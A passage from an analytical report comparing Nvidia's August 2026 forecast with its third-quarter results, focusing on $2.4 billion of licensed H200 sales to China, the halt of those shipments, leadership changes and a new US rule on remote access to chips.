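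The silence is not evidence that analysts expected zero sales, either. Some may have added their own estimates for China, while others may have accepted Nvidia's assumption. Knowing how many H200s were still under licence, or how many had shipped since 26 July, could have helped them decide. Nobody asked, so investors left the call without either figure.

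## How did the forecast compare with what happened?

On 17 November 2026, Nvidia reported third-quarter revenue of $115.8 billion, $7.8 billion above the midpoint of its August forecast. About $2.4 billion of that revenue came from licensed Hopper chips sold to China, where Nvidia had assumed it would sell no data-centre processors. It also said that it had stopped shipping those chips.

### What the $2.4 billion covers

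Kress gave the China figure on the call with analysts. A Reuters story republished by the Lebanese news site Ya Libnan and a Bloomberg story in Deccan Chronicle report the same amount, and both define it as sales of licensed Hopper data-centre products to China in the quarter. Nearly all of it was probably from H200s. It could include some H20s, but Nvidia had sold only about $60 million of those under its 2025 licences by January 2026.

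The definition leaves out networking equipment, which the August assumption also excluded. It also leaves out the Vera CPU, which the assumption most likely covered, so any Vera sales to Chinese clients would add to the $2.4 billion. The forecast of zero was therefore too low by at least $2.4 billion.

Nvidia's second-quarter figure for China, under $890 million, also included Hopper products, so the two quarters are comparable. The third-quarter figure was at least 2.7 times as high and made up 2.2% of that quarter's $107.6 billion of data-centre revenue. That is about two days of Nvidia's data-centre sales, compared with less than one day in the second quarter.

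The US government's 25% tariff on these chips could have come to as much as $600 million.

### How much of the difference came from China?

The last column of the table excludes the licensed Hopper sales. The gross margin in that column is based on an assumed 50% margin on those chips, because Nvidia does not publish the actual figure.

| | August forecast | Result | Result without licensed Hopper sales to China |
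| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | $105.8 billion to $110.2 billion | $115.8 billion | $113.4 billion |
| Difference from the $108.0 billion midpoint | | $7.8 billion | $5.4 billion |
| Gross margin | 73.5% to 74.5% | 74.8% | About 75.3% |

China accounts for about 30% of the $7.8 billion. Nvidia would have beaten the top of its range by more than $3 billion without any H200 sales there. But if the rest of the business had brought in exactly $108.0 billion, the China sales would have lifted revenue to $110.4 billion, just above the range.

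The forecast left out data-centre chip sales to China that came to 2.1% of revenue, the largest error the assumption of no such sales had produced. The share was at most 0.9% in the July quarter and 0.1% or less in the three quarters before that. In dollars, though, Nvidia underestimated sales to its other customers by more than twice as much as it underestimated sales to China.

A forecast based on the second quarter's sales would have been only a little more accurate. It would have put revenue from China at no more than $890 million, which was at least $1.5 billion too low. The range that Kress gave for the H20 in August 2025, $2 billion to $5 billion, would have been right for the H200 a year later, but nobody had a good reason to reuse it after the H20 orders failed to appear.

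Nvidia may already have made some of the sales when it published the forecast. ByteDance and Tencent had reportedly received 20,000 H200s by mid-August. At an illustrative price of $25,000 a chip, those would account for about a fifth of the total if they all counted towards the third quarter.

Analysts had expected revenue of $109.1 billion, according to *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* (Wheatley, 2026). That was only $1.1 billion above the midpoint of Nvidia's forecast, and analysts usually expect the company to beat its midpoint, so they can't have allowed much for H200 sales in China. Without China, Nvidia would still have beaten their revenue estimate by $4.3 billion, and its data-centre revenue would still have been higher than the $101.87 billion they expected.

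Most of the growth came from newer products sold elsewhere. Data-centre revenue rose by $18.6 billion from the second quarter, and licensed Hopper sales to China accounted for 8% to 13% of that increase. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026), which reprints the company's press release, describes Vera Rubin as the fastest product ramp in Nvidia's history. Kress had predicted in August that Vera Rubin would bring in about 20% of the quarter's data-centre revenue. That share would be about $21.5 billion, nine times the China sales.

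### More deliveries, and a stockpile in Hong Kong

In August, press reports named only ByteDance and Tencent as having received H200s. People familiar with the matter told Reuters that several major Chinese internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each by mid-November.

Those deliveries may not account for all of the revenue. At $25,000 a chip, $2.4 billion would buy 96,000 H200s, more than "several" lots of 10,000 would normally mean. Smaller companies may have bought some of the chips. Nvidia may also have sold complete systems, which cost more per chip, or sold chips to distributors such as Lenovo that had not yet passed them on.

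The roughly 600,000 H200s that Reuters reported in Hong Kong in early November are harder to reconcile with the revenue. Nvidia's licensed Hopper sales to China over both quarters came to less than $3.3 billion. Spread over 600,000 chips, that would be under $5,500 each, far below any plausible price for an H200. Unless the estimate of 600,000 is much too high, Nvidia had not recorded revenue from most of these chips by the end of the quarter. It may still have owned them, or it may have placed them with distributors on terms that delayed the sale.

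The number is also close to the 500,000 H200s that Nvidia was reportedly holding in August. The two estimates could describe much of the same stock at different times.

Beijing limited sales more than US approvals did in these months. If the estimate of $10 billion in approved licences is right, Nvidia had used at most a third of them by 25 October. ServerNews' *NVIDIA больше не будет продавать Китаю ускорители H200* (2026), a Russian report based on one from TechCrunch, says that China had mostly refused to take the chips even before Nvidia stopped shipping them. Large Chinese users of computing power still wanted Nvidia's hardware. Sales had risen sharply even though Beijing was still blocking most of what Nvidia could have delivered.

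### What Nvidia said about stopping

Kress told analysts that Nvidia was "no longer shipping" licensed Hopper data-centre products to China and that its guidance did not include any. According to Reuters, she said there were no current plans for further shipments. She did not explain why shipments had stopped or whether they would resume.

Kress was quoted only on what Nvidia was doing on 17 November, but several news reports also made claims about its future sales. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* (2026) used the future tense in its headline, although the article says that Nvidia had already stopped shipping. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) also reported that Nvidia "will stop selling" the H200 in China, and ServerNews wrote that the company no longer intended to sell it there. Nvidia had reversed a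 similar decision in March, when it restarted H200 production for Chinese customers.

Kress did not give the date of the last shipment either. It could have left before the quarter ended on 25 October or in the three weeks after. The chips in Hong Kong could still reach customers if Beijing let them into the mainland, even though Nvidia had stopped shipments.

The decision to halt shipments was separate from the licences. Reuters wrote that the halt raised doubts about the future of the licensing arrangement between Washington and Beijing, not that the arrangement had ended.

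### The fifth zero

Nvidia forecast fourth-quarter revenue of $130.0 billion, plus or minus 3%, or $126.1 billion to $133.9 billion. In the press release, as reprinted by TechPowerUp, Nvidia again said it "is not assuming any Data Center compute revenue from China". This was the fifth outlook in a row with that assumption, and the wording had not changed since February.

In August the forecast of no revenue was compatible with continuing sales, since Nvidia had licences, stock and customers and had not said it would stop. In November, however, Kress ruled out current shipments of the only data-centre chips that Nvidia was known to be selling in China under licence, so the forecast then reflected the company's plans as well as caution.

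Nvidia forecast that revenue would grow in the fourth quarter without these sales. The forecast is 12.3% above the third quarter's total revenue of $115.8 billion, and 14.6% above the $113.4 billion that excludes licensed Hopper sales to China. Much of the increase is because the fourth quarter has 14 weeks instead of 13. Forecast revenue per week is $9.29 billion, about 4% more than the third quarter's $8.91 billion, or about 6% more if the China sales are left out of the third quarter.

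If shipments to China resumed and brought in another $2.4 billion, they would add less than 2% to fourth-quarter revenue. The forecast's margin is $3.9 billion, up from $2.16 billion in August, so revenue could still fall within the forecast range.

Wheatley reported that analysts had expected a forecast of $125.1 billion. Nvidia's forecast was higher, even though it included no data-centre chip revenue from China. The shares rose more than 4% in late trading, ending a week of losses, and Wheatley attributed the rise to the strong forecast. Kress had also raised Nvidia's growth forecast for fiscal 2028 from 70% to 75%.

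### A new chief executive and a new committee

On 12 November, five days before the results, Nvidia had announced Huang's resignation as president and chief executive. Kerravala (2026), in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*, reports that Harvey Jones, the board's chair, told investors the resignation followed behaviour inconsistent with the company's code of conduct. Huang said on the day of the results that he was willing to return. Jones replied within hours that the board "does not intend to reinstate Jensen as CEO", and he took no questions about the board's investigation.

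Kress became interim chief executive and remained chief financial officer. The company had begun looking for a permanent successor, according to the Chinese financial site 东方财富网's report on the earnings call, *英伟达财报电话会* (2026).

On the day of the results, Nvidia also announced a board committee to oversee national security policy, export controls and global trade risk, Technopolis News reported. The committee could influence any decision to resume shipments, but its creation doesn't show whether it would favour resuming them.

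Huang had been the company's most prominent advocate of selling to China. In April he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that conceding the market would be "a disservice to our country". His departure, the new committee and the halt all became public within a week, but there is little evidence that any one of them caused another. Beijing was already withholding approval for large imports before Huang resigned, and the last shipment may also have left before then. Kress had been presenting forecasts without Chinese data-centre compute for a year while Huang was chief executive. Her remarks on the call do not show whether she would have said the same thing about shipments if he had stayed.

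Kerravala points out that the third-quarter results cannot reflect the change of leadership, because the quarter closed before Huang left. The same is true of the $2.4 billion in sales, all of which Nvidia made under Huang.

### The US rule on computing power outside China

On 16 November, the day before the results, the US government issued a rule aimed at another way of using Nvidia's chips, renting time on them in data centres abroad. ServerNews noted that some Chinese AI models show signs of having been trained on Grace Blackwell, Nvidia systems that the US bans from export to China. The training probably took place in other countries.

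ServerNews describes the rule as a ban on using advanced American chips in foreign data centres that serve Chinese customers remotely. Operators that want to buy these chips would have to prove to US authorities that they have no such customers. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, instead describes a licence requirement, in force from 19 November, for data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. A licence requirement allows exceptions, but it can work as a ban if the government refuses most applications.

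Neither description covers the H200s that Nvidia had been sending to Chinese buyers, which already needed their own licences, so the rule alone does not explain the halt.

The rule could cost Nvidia much more than the halt does. According to ServerNews, the investment bank Jefferies estimated that the rule would reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year. Four quarters of licensed Hopper sales at the third-quarter rate would come to $9.6 billion, less than a quarter of even the lower estimate. Hardly any of the loss would show up in the outlook's line on China, because that line almost certainly leaves out sales to data-centre operators in other countries.

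Kress disagreed, arguing that the rule would not affect Nvidia's total revenue because so many customers were waiting for Vera Rubin and other advanced products. Her August figures make this plausible, since they implied roughly $118 billion of demand in fiscal 2028 that Nvidia could not supply. Even if the rule removed $62 billion of demand, Nvidia would still have more orders than it could fill, as long as its customers' forecasts were realistic. Jefferies could therefore be right about how much business Nvidia would lose from affected data centres, while Kress could be right that other buyers would replace it.

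That argument depends on the shortage lasting. ServerNews warned that Nvidia could eventually lose customers in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia, and that operators unable to satisfy the US authorities might switch to other companies' chips. It cited unsourced estimates that up to 20% of Nvidia's revenue depends on demand connected with China. For the third quarter, that would be up to $23 billion, nearly ten times the licensed Hopper sales. The 20% figure is an upper limit and presumably includes business the rule does not affect.

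### The position in early December

By early December the remote-access rule had been in force for about two weeks, and Congress was considering further restrictions. The rule partly overlaps with the Remote Access Security Act, the bill on cloud services that Nvidia had warned about in August. However, the rule applies to the sale of chips to data centres. An administration can withdraw its own rule more easily than Congress can repeal a law, so the bill could still make a difference.

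The Washington Sun (2026) reported in *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* that lawmakers were also considering stricter chip controls in the annual defence bill and were seeking Trump's approval. Trump had allowed the H200 exports, and his view would matter to any attempt to restrict them by law.

Nvidia's fourth quarter ends on 31 January 2027. If the company sells no data-centre processors in China during that period, the quarter will be the first without licensed Hopper sales there since the one that ended in April 2026.
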